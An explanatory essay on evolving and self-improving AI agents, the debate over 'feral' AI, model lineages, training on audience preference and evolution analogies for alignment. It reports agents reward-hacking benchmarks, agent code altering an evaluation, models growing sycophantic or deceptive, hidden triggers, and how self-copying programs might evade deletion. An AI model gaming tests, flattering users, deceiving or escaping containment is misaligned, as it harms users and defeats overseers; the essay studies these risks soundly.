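In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The system accepted only two rewrites in a second run and four in a third.

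The highest of many noisy grades tends to rise even without real progress, so the more important evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used for selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four. One required improving a physics-based weather forecasting program, although none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics.

The original agent always built on its best solution and put the full history of its work into every request to the model. The final agent switched between five strategies and replaced the full history with short summaries. On two of the benchmarks, the summaries made a typical request about fifty times shorter, which left money for more attempts.

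The final agent also contained a rule to prevent it from choosing a solution that had scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the benchmark runs, it never changed a choice. It had probably survived because it came with useful changes, like the polite greeting in the earlier example. Directed variation can therefore leave useless features in an agent, and the researchers say they can't tell which parts of the final agent produce its performance.

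Another change fixed one of the evaluations, which had crashed completely whenever a single test case failed. The fix shows that the agent's code could alter how an evaluation behaved. This change looks harmless, but an agent with the same access could also weaken a test.

Srikanth and colleagues found that agents cheated less as they evolved, although they had not been selected for honesty. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers then checked whether the programs were still faster when run as part of real training. What the researchers counted as reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for Weco's agent. This is encouraging, but with only 38 cases, the difference between the final agent and Weco's is just three cases.

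### Does the improved agent improve things faster?

In the main AIDE² run, Weco's agent made all the rewrites, using Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and never took over the outer loop. Each rewrite built on the last, but the agent making them did not improve. The run therefore resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which one unchanging agent writes all the changes.

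Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately. They put an evolved agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. Both started from the same inner agent. The evolved agent reached an average final grade of 0.780, and Weco's agent 0.782. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion.

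The researchers call this the "ignition test" because self-improvement can accelerate only if improved agents are also better at making improvements. The result neither establishes nor rules out such acceleration. More runs would help, but the researchers say they would be too expensive.

### Changing the weights as well

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both keep their models' weights fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite its training script and train a new model, but they left this out because of the cost and complexity.

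Srikanth and colleagues cite two 2026 projects, by Tiwari and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, that adapt a model's weights together with its prompts or the wider code around it. In both projects, the agent is separate from the procedure that improves it, so the improved agent doesn't carry out the next improvement.

The language models that write the code in AIDE² keep the same weights throughout, but one group of tasks involves training small models, which the agents' programs can do by gradient descent. In that case, gradient descent adjusts the small model's weights, the inner agent selects between training programs, and the outer loop selects between agents.

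### When the opponents change

All these systems use tests that people fixed in advance. Once an agent solves nearly every problem, the test can no longer distinguish better agents from worse ones. One way to avoid this is self-play, in which a system competes against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent improves as the player does, so the games remain challenging. Self-play has produced very strong players of backgammon, chess, Go and several video games.

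Kumar and colleagues studied such a contest in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more small programs, called warriors, share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself or search the memory for enemies. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini as the mutation operator. They gave it a warrior's code, a short manual and an instruction to improve the warrior, but no battle results. Its changes were therefore less directed than those in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

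Each battle had a fixed scoring rule. With N warriors and T time steps, the survivors shared N/T points at every step. If two warriors fought and one crashed halfway through, the loser got 0.5 points and the winner got 1.5. A warrior could score more by surviving longer or by eliminating others sooner.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96 per cent of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior could do so against only 28 per cent, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

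They then ran the contest in rounds, first evolving a warrior to beat a human-written one, then evolving a new warrior in each later round to beat the winners of earlier rounds. In 96 such runs, the winners became better on average against 317 human-written warriors that they had not trained against. One evolved warrior won or drew against about 85 per cent of them.

Tests against human-written warriors were needed to show general improvement, because a program that beats all its predecessors may only have found a way to exploit them, as paper beats rock without being a better move in general. Kumar and colleagues found such rock-paper-scissors cycles among their warriors, but there were 77 per cent fewer cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest.

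A longer history also makes the objective change more slowly. Because the original human-written warrior stays among the opponents, the first winner makes up half the opposition in the next round, but the ninth only a tenth. The warriors' behaviour changed less from round to round, and warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, though their code remained different. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

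Preserving variety within each round also helped. The researchers sorted warriors by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and a new warrior replaced an old one only if it did better in the same category. When they put all the warriors in a single category, the results were significantly worse. Keeping candidates that were not yet the best was useful here, as it was in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

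### When the tasks or the judges change

A system can also invent its own tasks. An earlier system called POET evolved learning environments together with the agents that had to cope with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for coding agents, so that improvement would no longer depend on one set of problems. But a program that invents problems needs a rule for which ones to keep. Problems that every agent or no agent can solve are useless for selecting between agents, and even a suitably difficult problem may not be worth solving.

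*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, describes a system that evolves agents and evaluators together. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) quotes Iacob's objection to fixed tests: "The test does not merely measure progress, it defines it." In his team's system, the evaluation becomes harder as the agents improve.

A harder evaluation is not always better. If a reviewer and a programmer evolved only to satisfy each other, they could come to agree on bad code. The version for programming has some protection against this because, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the system still runs the full Polyglot tests after a reviewer agent gives an early opinion on each problem. *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026) also evolves its measure of quality, and judges success by whether the measure can match one based on correct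 answers. Without such an outside check, a changing evaluator could lead a system to a wrong target, as a fixed one does in Lo and Zhao's theorem.

A moving objective is therefore different from having no objective:

| System | What changes | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' code | Test problems and rule for choosing parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, on programming | The agents and their reviewers | Polyglot tests |
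| Digital Red Queen | The warriors and their opponents | Rules of the game and the score for surviving |
| Tierra | The programs and their neighbours | The simulated computer, with no score for choosing which programs to copy |

In Digital Red Queen, a warrior's fitness depends on its rivals, as an organism's does. But a program still scores each candidate and uses the score to decide which to keep. In Tierra, by contrast, programs reproduced by copying themselves, whether or not anyone measured them. Systems can keep improving when their opponents or judges change, but these experiments don't show that they can keep improving without any judge.

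### Training inside a loop of proposals and tests

Developers of the most advanced models already use an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, gradient descent sets a model's weights. In the outer loop, researchers change the data, the design or the training method, train a model, test it, and keep the change for the next model if it helps. The changes are directed rather than random, and the tests are written objectives.

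AI is taking over parts of this outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues cite 2026 projects in which language models generate training data, choose data for pretraining or improve the pretraining procedure. AIDE² automates both proposals and decisions for a small set of tasks, though people chose the tasks, budgets and scoring.

The largest search in this literature used 10,000 OpenAI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, not to improve the agents themselves. The agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones, which Lo and Zhao compare to evolution. By OpenAI's account, the agents then spent another 17 hours writing their proposed solution in a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, could verify. No equivalent program can verify that an agent has become a better AI researcher, so a search for better researchers depends on benchmarks that agents may satisfy without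 becoming better at research.

It is also unclear how much a frontier developer would gain from evolving only the code around a model. Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger models may make some of this code unnecessary, but they expect tools and external memory to remain useful. In their experiments, the evolved code tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench but barely changed its score on Polyglot.

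Evolving the weights of a large model would be much slower. AIDE² tested about twelve rewrites a day because each test used short tasks and a small budget. If each test required a month of training, a single line of models would go through twelve steps a year. A laboratory could train several candidates at once or try changes on smaller models first, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

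## Who does the selecting once AI systems are in use

A laboratory that evolves agents with its own tests can see every variant and decide which to keep. It gives up some of this control when it releases a system. Customers then choose between products, and a platform may promote whatever keeps people using the platform. If the model is open-weight (anyone can download its weights), other developers can also alter it and publish the result.

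In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an exchange about whether people are still breeding AI under these conditions. The April paper on evolvable AI by Müller and colleagues criticised the domestication argument. Boudry condensed his longer essay into a letter in response, *Domesticated, not feral*, and Müller and colleagues replied in July. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but Boudry thinks the April paper overstates how close it is.

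Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the programming problems used to select which agents reproduce, and that none of the agents has reproduced in the wild.

### Many breeders or an ecology

Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Copying and modifying an open-weight model is cheap, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In a passage Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

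Boudry answers that many people with different tastes are still breeders. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through many separate decisions, often without realising it and without a central breeding programme. He adds that a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one type, such as a selfish and power-hungry one, just as dogs became many breeds.

Boudry is right that such selection isn't blind, but his answer doesn't restore control. A medieval farmer who disliked a variety could stop sowing it, but he couldn't stop his neighbours from sowing it. A developer who regrets publishing a model's weights is in the same position. If 99 users in 100 reject a harmful version, the remaining one can still keep and share it. Having many breeders may therefore keep AI from becoming uniformly harmful but make any particular harmful type very hard to remove.

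### Engagement and docility

Even if a company selects for docility, its customers may not. Müller and colleagues argue that selection acts at several stages of an AI system's life. Platforms may favour engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers may favour skill at attacking. Selection at these later stages could bring back traits that the company had bred out.

Boudry accepts this but calls it breeding by people with bad intentions. He compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes for profit. The cigarettes were harmful but not selfish. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a higher content of THC, its main intoxicating chemical. Boudry thinks saying the plant was in control explains nothing.

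The harm is largely undisputed, so what matters is whether anyone chose it. If a company deliberately breeds an addictive chatbot, a government can punish the company. But a platform might select only for time spent using the product and also get more flattery, because the two are correlated. The tobacco comparison fits this case less well, because nobody designed the harmful trait and the company may not know it exists.

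Later selection can also be beneficial. Boudry cites the policy writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for making those models behave as intended.

### Whether tests can reveal rare failures

Müller and colleagues warn that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures, and Boudry answers that breeders have nearly always selected by behaviour.

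Testers who don't understand how a model works can miss rare failures, even though breeders managed without understanding genes. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks. A tester who sets 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If users then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Every copy of the model has the same fault, so the harm isn't limited to the people nearby, as it is with a faulty dog. Testers can improve their chances of finding failures by trying to provoke them, but only if they can guess what might do so.

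A fault that appears only in response to a hidden trigger is even harder to find. Müller and colleagues wrote in April that AI systems already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry complains that they gave no reference. He thinks most apparent deception comes from language models' ability to continue stories, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might write.

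Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. The system could use that leverage to gain other abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Boudry argues that a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving people. That is a good reason to doubt that the model has a selfish plan, but a false answer can still mislead a tester.

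### Containment and resistance

Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria, and Boudry accepts the comparison. The outcome also depends on whether the population is growing or shrinking, so the comparison doesn't show that imperfect containment must fail.

Suppose 1,000 unsupervised programs each make ten copies a day and then stop running, and a security team deletes 95 per cent of the copies. Each program leaves half a surviving copy on average, so the population halves every day and makes about 20,000 copies in total before it dies out. If one new copy in a million gains a way to hide from the team by chance, the chance that such a copy ever appears is only about 2 per cent. If the team deletes only 85 per cent, each program leaves 1.5 surviving copies on average, so the population grows and a copy that can hide will almost certainly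 appear.

Imperfect containment can therefore succeed if it shrinks the population quickly enough. But the one-in-a-million chance applies to programs that change at random, and programs that can rewrite their own code might find a hiding place much more often. If one copy in a thousand did, about 20 such copies would appear before the population died out, even with 95 per cent deletion. The comparison with antibiotics becomes more worrying as AI gets better at designing variants.

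### The precedent of computer viruses

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and programmers have built some viruses to mutate their own code. But defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's survival only if one system improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very implausible.

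Müller and colleagues didn't take up this comparison with computer viruses in July. Viruses are good evidence that defenders can live with a constant supply of hostile software, but weaker evidence about software that evolves, because people write the viruses and invent most of the improvements. Defenders have had decades of practice against opponents who need time to devise each new attack, and an AI system that could find security flaws by itself might not leave them that time. Defenders could use their own AI to find the flaws first, but they would still have to repair every affected computer.

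In the April paper, Müller and colleagues used a biological virus as a warning and asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus behind the Covid-19 pandemic came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood them. They meant that before the pandemic people already knew how animal diseases could reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited the risk. Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen all the routes.

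### Acting before the evidence is in

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

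Boudry replies that the principle tends to leave out the harm that caution can cause. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots. He accepts that a narrower rule might make sense for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and call for absolute central control over AI reproduction. Taken literally, that would end the free sharing of open-weight models, which is already common.

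### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models that developers had shared freely on Hugging Face. They drew family trees of the models using records of which model each developer had started from.

One family tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and includes 146 descendants. Its 18 children are five fine-tuned versions and 13 quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but the tree still spans five generations. Some models in other families are nearly 40 generations removed from their family's first model.

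As a stand-in for DNA, Laufer and colleagues used descriptions of each model's traits, such as its licence, its languages and the task it performs. Models in the same family had much more similar descriptions than models picked at random, as one would expect if developers keep much of what they start with.

Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If a parent has ten traits and two change at random in each child, each child shares eight with the parent, but two siblings share only about 6.4 on average, because different traits usually change in each. If the same two traits change in the same way in both children, the siblings share all ten with each other and still only eight with the parent.

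The developers tended to make the same changes. In 15 per cent of about 320,000 cases, a derived model had a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes led away from commercial or restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, and towards licences with fewer limits on use. Some of the changes may have broken the terms of the original licence. Fine-tuned models also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. A parent's documentation was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

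These results count against Boudry's suggestion that many breeders will pull AI in many directions, because thousands of developers without a common plan changed their models in similar ways. But licences and languages are poor evidence about docility or selfishness, and a developer can change a licence without affecting the model's behaviour.

The results also don't show that selection caused the changes. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the changes reflect market pressure or developers' habits. They call them "drifts", although biologists use that word for changes due to chance. In the Price equation, a difference between a parent and its children belongs to the transmission term. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with such licences left more descendants because of them, which a comparison of parents with children cannot show. The documents probably became shorter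 because software for fine-tuning often writes them automatically.

### Training on what audiences prefer

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether selection for engagement makes models less honest, which licences and documents don't reveal. They trained two language models, each with about eight billion weights, on the preferences of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign messages for election candidates and social media posts about news articles.

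In each case, a model wrote two messages from the same information. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou fine-tuned the model only on the more popular message. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false claims and other harmful content.

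The table gives the results of the second version. A gain of 5 points means the audience chose the trained model's message over the original model's 55 per cent of the time.

| Task and model | Gain in audience preference | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
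| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in campaign messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media also increased. Most rates stayed low. The paper's largest increase, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, was Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of social media posts.

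Popularity and deception did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). This is close to the simulated result, but it confirms only that people found the pitches more appealing.

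This experiment trained models on audience feedback but did not make a population of models compete. The audience selected messages, and gradient descent then made a single model more likely to write similar ones. In the simulated market for arithmetic, by contrast, whole agents went bankrupt and successful ones left descendants. El and Zou measured the changes against models without this training, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of them. Comparing the results with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much the audience's choices contributed.

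### User approval and GPT-4o

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later.

User approval influenced this update twice. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Before the full release, it tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and its other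 tests looked good. It released the update mainly because the users' response was positive.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A person can enjoy each flattering answer and still be worse off after a month of them, which a rating of a single answer can't measure.

The case partly supports both sides. Müller and colleagues warn that selection for engagement can undo earlier selection, and user approval apparently strengthened a trait that OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged. OpenAI did not intend to make the model sycophantic, so the comparison with cigarette makers doesn't fit well. But it noticed the problem within days, restored an earlier version and began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, much as Boudry expects a breeder to do.

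OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version because it controlled the copies that ChatGPT used. If it had released the weights for download, it could have published a corrected version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Some people would probably have kept using the flattering version because they liked it.

### When a system could become a lineage

AI systems have copied themselves in test settings, but copying alone is not heritable variation under selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers and regulators to check for all the ingredients of evolution together. They argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to enforce unless people can measure when a system is moving from one to the other. Their central question is "Can this system become a lineage?" To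 answer it, an assessor would examine five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist
- whether it can vary by rewriting, fine-tuning or merging parts of itself
- whether benchmarks, users, markets or other pressures favour some variants
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots

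In Continual Harness, a 2026 system, an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory while it works, without starting again. A test before release might not show how the agent will behave after these revisions.

Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records, including which models they merged and how they changed the agents' prompts and memories. Before releasing an agent, developers would have to ensure that it could not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. They would also need to be able to revoke each variant, and the agent would have to pass shutdown tests that the developers had specified in advance.

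Many ordinary products already have some of the five properties. The GPT-4o update, for example, involved lasting changes and selection by users, but OpenAI made the changes and the copies. Anyone assessing a system therefore has to specify which combinations matter and how much of each property is too much. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers in the conditions they propose.

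One possible measure is the average number of surviving copies that each copy of a system makes without human help. A lineage dies out if this number stays below one and can grow if it is above one. Testers could estimate the number in a sandbox, but the estimate would be too low if the sandbox had better defences than the computers the system could reach after release.

Lineage records would also have to survive repeated copying. On Hugging Face, documentation gets much shorter from parent model to child model, and some developers replace licences with ones that the original terms may not allow. Records that developers maintain by hand would probably deteriorate in the same way, so the software that makes new variants would have to write them automatically. Revoking a variant would be even harder, because every computer running it would have to check whether it was still authorised.

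## What biological evolution does and does not tell us about AI

If AI systems copied themselves with changes and some variants left more copies than others, they would evolve in the literal sense. Writers on AI also appeal to biological evolution in two ways that do not require AI systems to reproduce. Some use it as an analogy for training, in which natural selection stands for gradient descent and people stand for the trained model. Others treat it as evidence that intelligence can arise without a designer, which suggests that engineers can build it too.

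### Selected for reproduction, wanting other things

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies. A person's inclusive genetic fitness measures how well they spread their genes, both by having children and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. Few people try to maximise it. They want food, sex, friendship and respect, and many use contraception to have sex without having children. Few men donate to sperm banks, although donating could give them more descendants with little effort.

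Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied this to AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Gradient descent favours weights that score well on the loss function. If those weights produce a system with its own goals, the goals only need to lead to good scores during training. Suppose developers train a robot to leave buildings, and every exit in training has a green sign. A robot whose goal is to reach green signs scores as well as one whose goal is to leave. In a building with red exit signs and a green poster in the basement, the robot that seeks green signs would skilfully find its way to the basement.

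Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sweet food usually nourished our ancestors, so selection favoured a liking for sweetness, and people later invented sweeteners without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares think the aims of a trained AI could be just as hard to predict from its training.

The single example of humans is enough to show that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another, so a system trained on a loss function need not aim to lower the loss. The human case supports the stronger conclusion, that advanced AI will probably want things its developers would find alien, only if training resembles evolution in whatever respects caused the human mismatch.

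*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so people can't have failed to adopt them. This is true, but the argument works without a goal, since some genes that spread because of their effect on reproduction helped to build brains that pursue other things. The objection does point to one difference, which is that nobody was watching early humans and trying to correct what they wanted, whereas developers can test a model partway through training and change the rest of the process.

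### Training as a lifetime of learning

The most developed reply is that natural selection is the wrong counterpart for gradient descent. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued this in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn the full range of human intellectual work.

Byrnes splits the analogy between evolution and AI development into three claims: people write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one; the search does most of the design work, so people don't understand what it has found; and the inner algorithm then works as an AGI without further help from the search. He thinks any AGI will lack at least one of these features. In his preferred comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, and the code they write corresponds to the genome. Training corresponds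 to learning within a lifetime, and the trained model to an adult's way of thinking.

He points out that engineers who copy something in nature rarely copy the process that produced it. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, but they didn't breed generations of flying machines. People also invented the standard learning algorithms themselves. Automatic search has to run programs millions of times, so it suits those that are extremely complicated but need little computation, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well, because a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and people can work out the few simple principles behind the algorithm.

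Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, extended the reply to goals in essays from 2022 and 2023. His starting point is that selection could change the human brain only through the genome. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a study of how much computation transformative AI might need, puts the genome at about 750 megabytes and the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), or at least 130,000 synapses per byte. The genome can't list the strength of each connection, so it shapes them indirectly, by setting how the brain grows, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a network directly.

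Pope also argues that selection couldn't have made early humans want inclusive genetic fitness. None of them had the concept, so none had the desire, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that early humans couldn't infer the existence of DNA from what they saw and heard, so a desire to spread it would have had to be inborn. A language model, by contrast, is trained on countless descriptions of honesty and kindness, which can give it concepts that training can act on.

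A third point concerns the move from the ancestral environment to the modern one, which people who use the evolution analogy often compare to the release of an AI system. They say that selection trained humans in the ancestral environment and that humans misbehave in the modern one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope replies that people never finish training, because they keep learning from rewards and from failed predictions about what they will see or hear. On this view, ancient and modern people are separate training runs of the same learning system in different surroundings, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a finished model meets conditions that were absent from its training.

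Pope therefore regards upbringing as much better evidence than evolution about how a learner acquires its aims. The human species evolved once, under conditions nobody recorded, but researchers can study the billions of people who are learning now. People's values are usually related to experiences they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to wipe them out after gaining great power.

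### What the lifetime comparison leaves out

Upbringing shapes values only in combination with an inherited reward system. A kitten raised alongside children won't share their taste for sweets, because cats can't taste sugar. If engineers take evolution's place, as Byrnes proposes, they have to write the reward system, and they face a problem like the one that produced the human sweet tooth. A test score or a user's thumbs-up is a stand-in for what a developer wants, as sweetness was for nourishment. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is more direct evidence of this danger than anything in human prehistory. Byrnes expects that matching a system's learned goals to its intended ones will be very difficult on either account, and he doesn't claim that his comparison shows that AI is safe.

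People don't simply pursue their rewards either. Pope gives the example of a button that would fill a person's brain with pleasure but kill a relative. Most people would refuse to press it, because they care about the relative more than about the reward signal that helped them learn to care. The weak conclusion, that a trained system need not aim at what its training rewarded, therefore holds whichever comparison is right. The disagreement is over how far learned aims differ from the rewarded behaviour, and whether developers can predict the differences.

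The distinction between separate training runs also gives less protection than it seems to. Developers regularly train new models for new kinds of work and may reuse a reward designed for the old kind. A reward that encouraged helpful answers in short conversations might encourage something else in an agent that runs a business for a month. The agent would be a new learner in a new environment with an old reward system, which is how Pope describes modern people. Developers can correct the reward far faster than natural selection can alter human taste, but only after they notice the fault.

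AI training doesn't closely resemble a human lifetime either. By Cotra's figures, the language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She suggests that babies may need less experience because they inherit some grasp of faces, objects and language. A network that starts from random weights has to learn these in training, so its training covers some of what people inherit through evolution as well as what they learn growing up.

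Byrnes also expected an AGI to keep changing its inner algorithm while it thought about a problem, as people do. He compared a person without this ability to an amnesiac. Today's language models generally keep their weights fixed while they answer, and use the text in their context window as temporary memory. Yet according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by early 2026 they could do most tasks that take people seconds and were progressing through tasks that take hours.

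Current models fit the evolution analogy better than Byrnes thought an AGI would. People wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent produced abilities that they can't fully explain and that work after training has stopped. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who was writing about AGI and accepted that GPT-3 already learned in a limited sense while running.

### Genome, brain and culture

Much of the dispute comes down to which part of biology corresponds to which part of AI:

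| Biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers improving their designs |
| Genome | Weights | Architecture, learning rule and reward |
| Learning within a lifetime | What a system learns while in use | Gradient descent |
| Adult brain | The system at work | Trained weights |
| Culture | Knowledge that systems build up and share after training | Training data |

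"Architecture" here means the layout of a network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect.

The claim that training can influence goals only indirectly depends on comparing the genome to a model's weights. This is the weakest match in the table, because the weights hold what the model has learned, while the genome holds almost nothing that an adult has learned. The more hopeful claim, that an AI's values will stay close to what training rewarded, depends on comparing gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. It also requires artificial learners to form values roughly as people do, which the mapping doesn't prove.

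AI development can resemble both evolution and learning in childhood, because laboratories select between training recipes while gradient descent sets the weights within each run. Even if gradient descent closely resembled learning in childhood, the selection between recipes could favour models whose faults tests do not detect.

The choice of column affects forecasts of AI's abilities as well as its goals. Human technology advanced rapidly within a few thousand years, although brains hardly changed in that time. Some writers expect AI to make a similar leap, which they call a sharp left turn. Its abilities would suddenly spread to many fields while the methods that kept it safe stopped working. If the evolution column is the right one, gradient descent would slowly produce a system that then learned far faster by itself.

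Pope explains the human leap by the easing of a bottleneck. In a species without culture, everything a brain has learned disappears at death. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection adjusts the population's genes only once. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, each generation passes on the equivalent of about 120,000 updates, so knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

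Pope thinks AI developers have no such wasted learning to recover. A model's weights keep what it learns throughout training, and developers put most of their computation into a few large runs instead of millions of short-lived learners. He accepts that AI could still improve very quickly if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. But he expects these feedback loops to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and thinks researchers should study them directly.

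Pope's account overstates the biological barrier to passing on what is learned. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, as when young songbirds copy the songs of older ones, so human culture enormously expanded something that already existed. A smaller version of the bottleneck may also exist in AI. An agent that spends hours learning to use a company's software often loses those lessons when the task ends. If millions of agents could suddenly keep and share such lessons, their abilities might rise quickly, for the reason he gives in the human case. The gain would probably be much smaller than the human one, because the models' weights already hold so much knowledge.

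Evolution is still useful in forecasting AI progress, because researchers who know why humans leapt ahead have a better idea of what to look for elsewhere, including how much learning AI systems currently discard. Pope goes too far in concluding that once people understand the cause of that leap, they should stop citing evolution in such forecasts, even as an illustration.

### Proof that intelligence is possible

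The third use of evolution begins from the fact that human intelligence exists. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, where birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce it too before long.

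Evolution shows that intelligence doesn't need a designer with foresight. Natural selection can't favor a useless organ for the use it will have in a million years. Each of our ancestors had to live and reproduce with the brain it had, so there was at least one path from simple nervous systems to human brains on which every stage worked well enough. This is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence requires something that physical processes can't produce.

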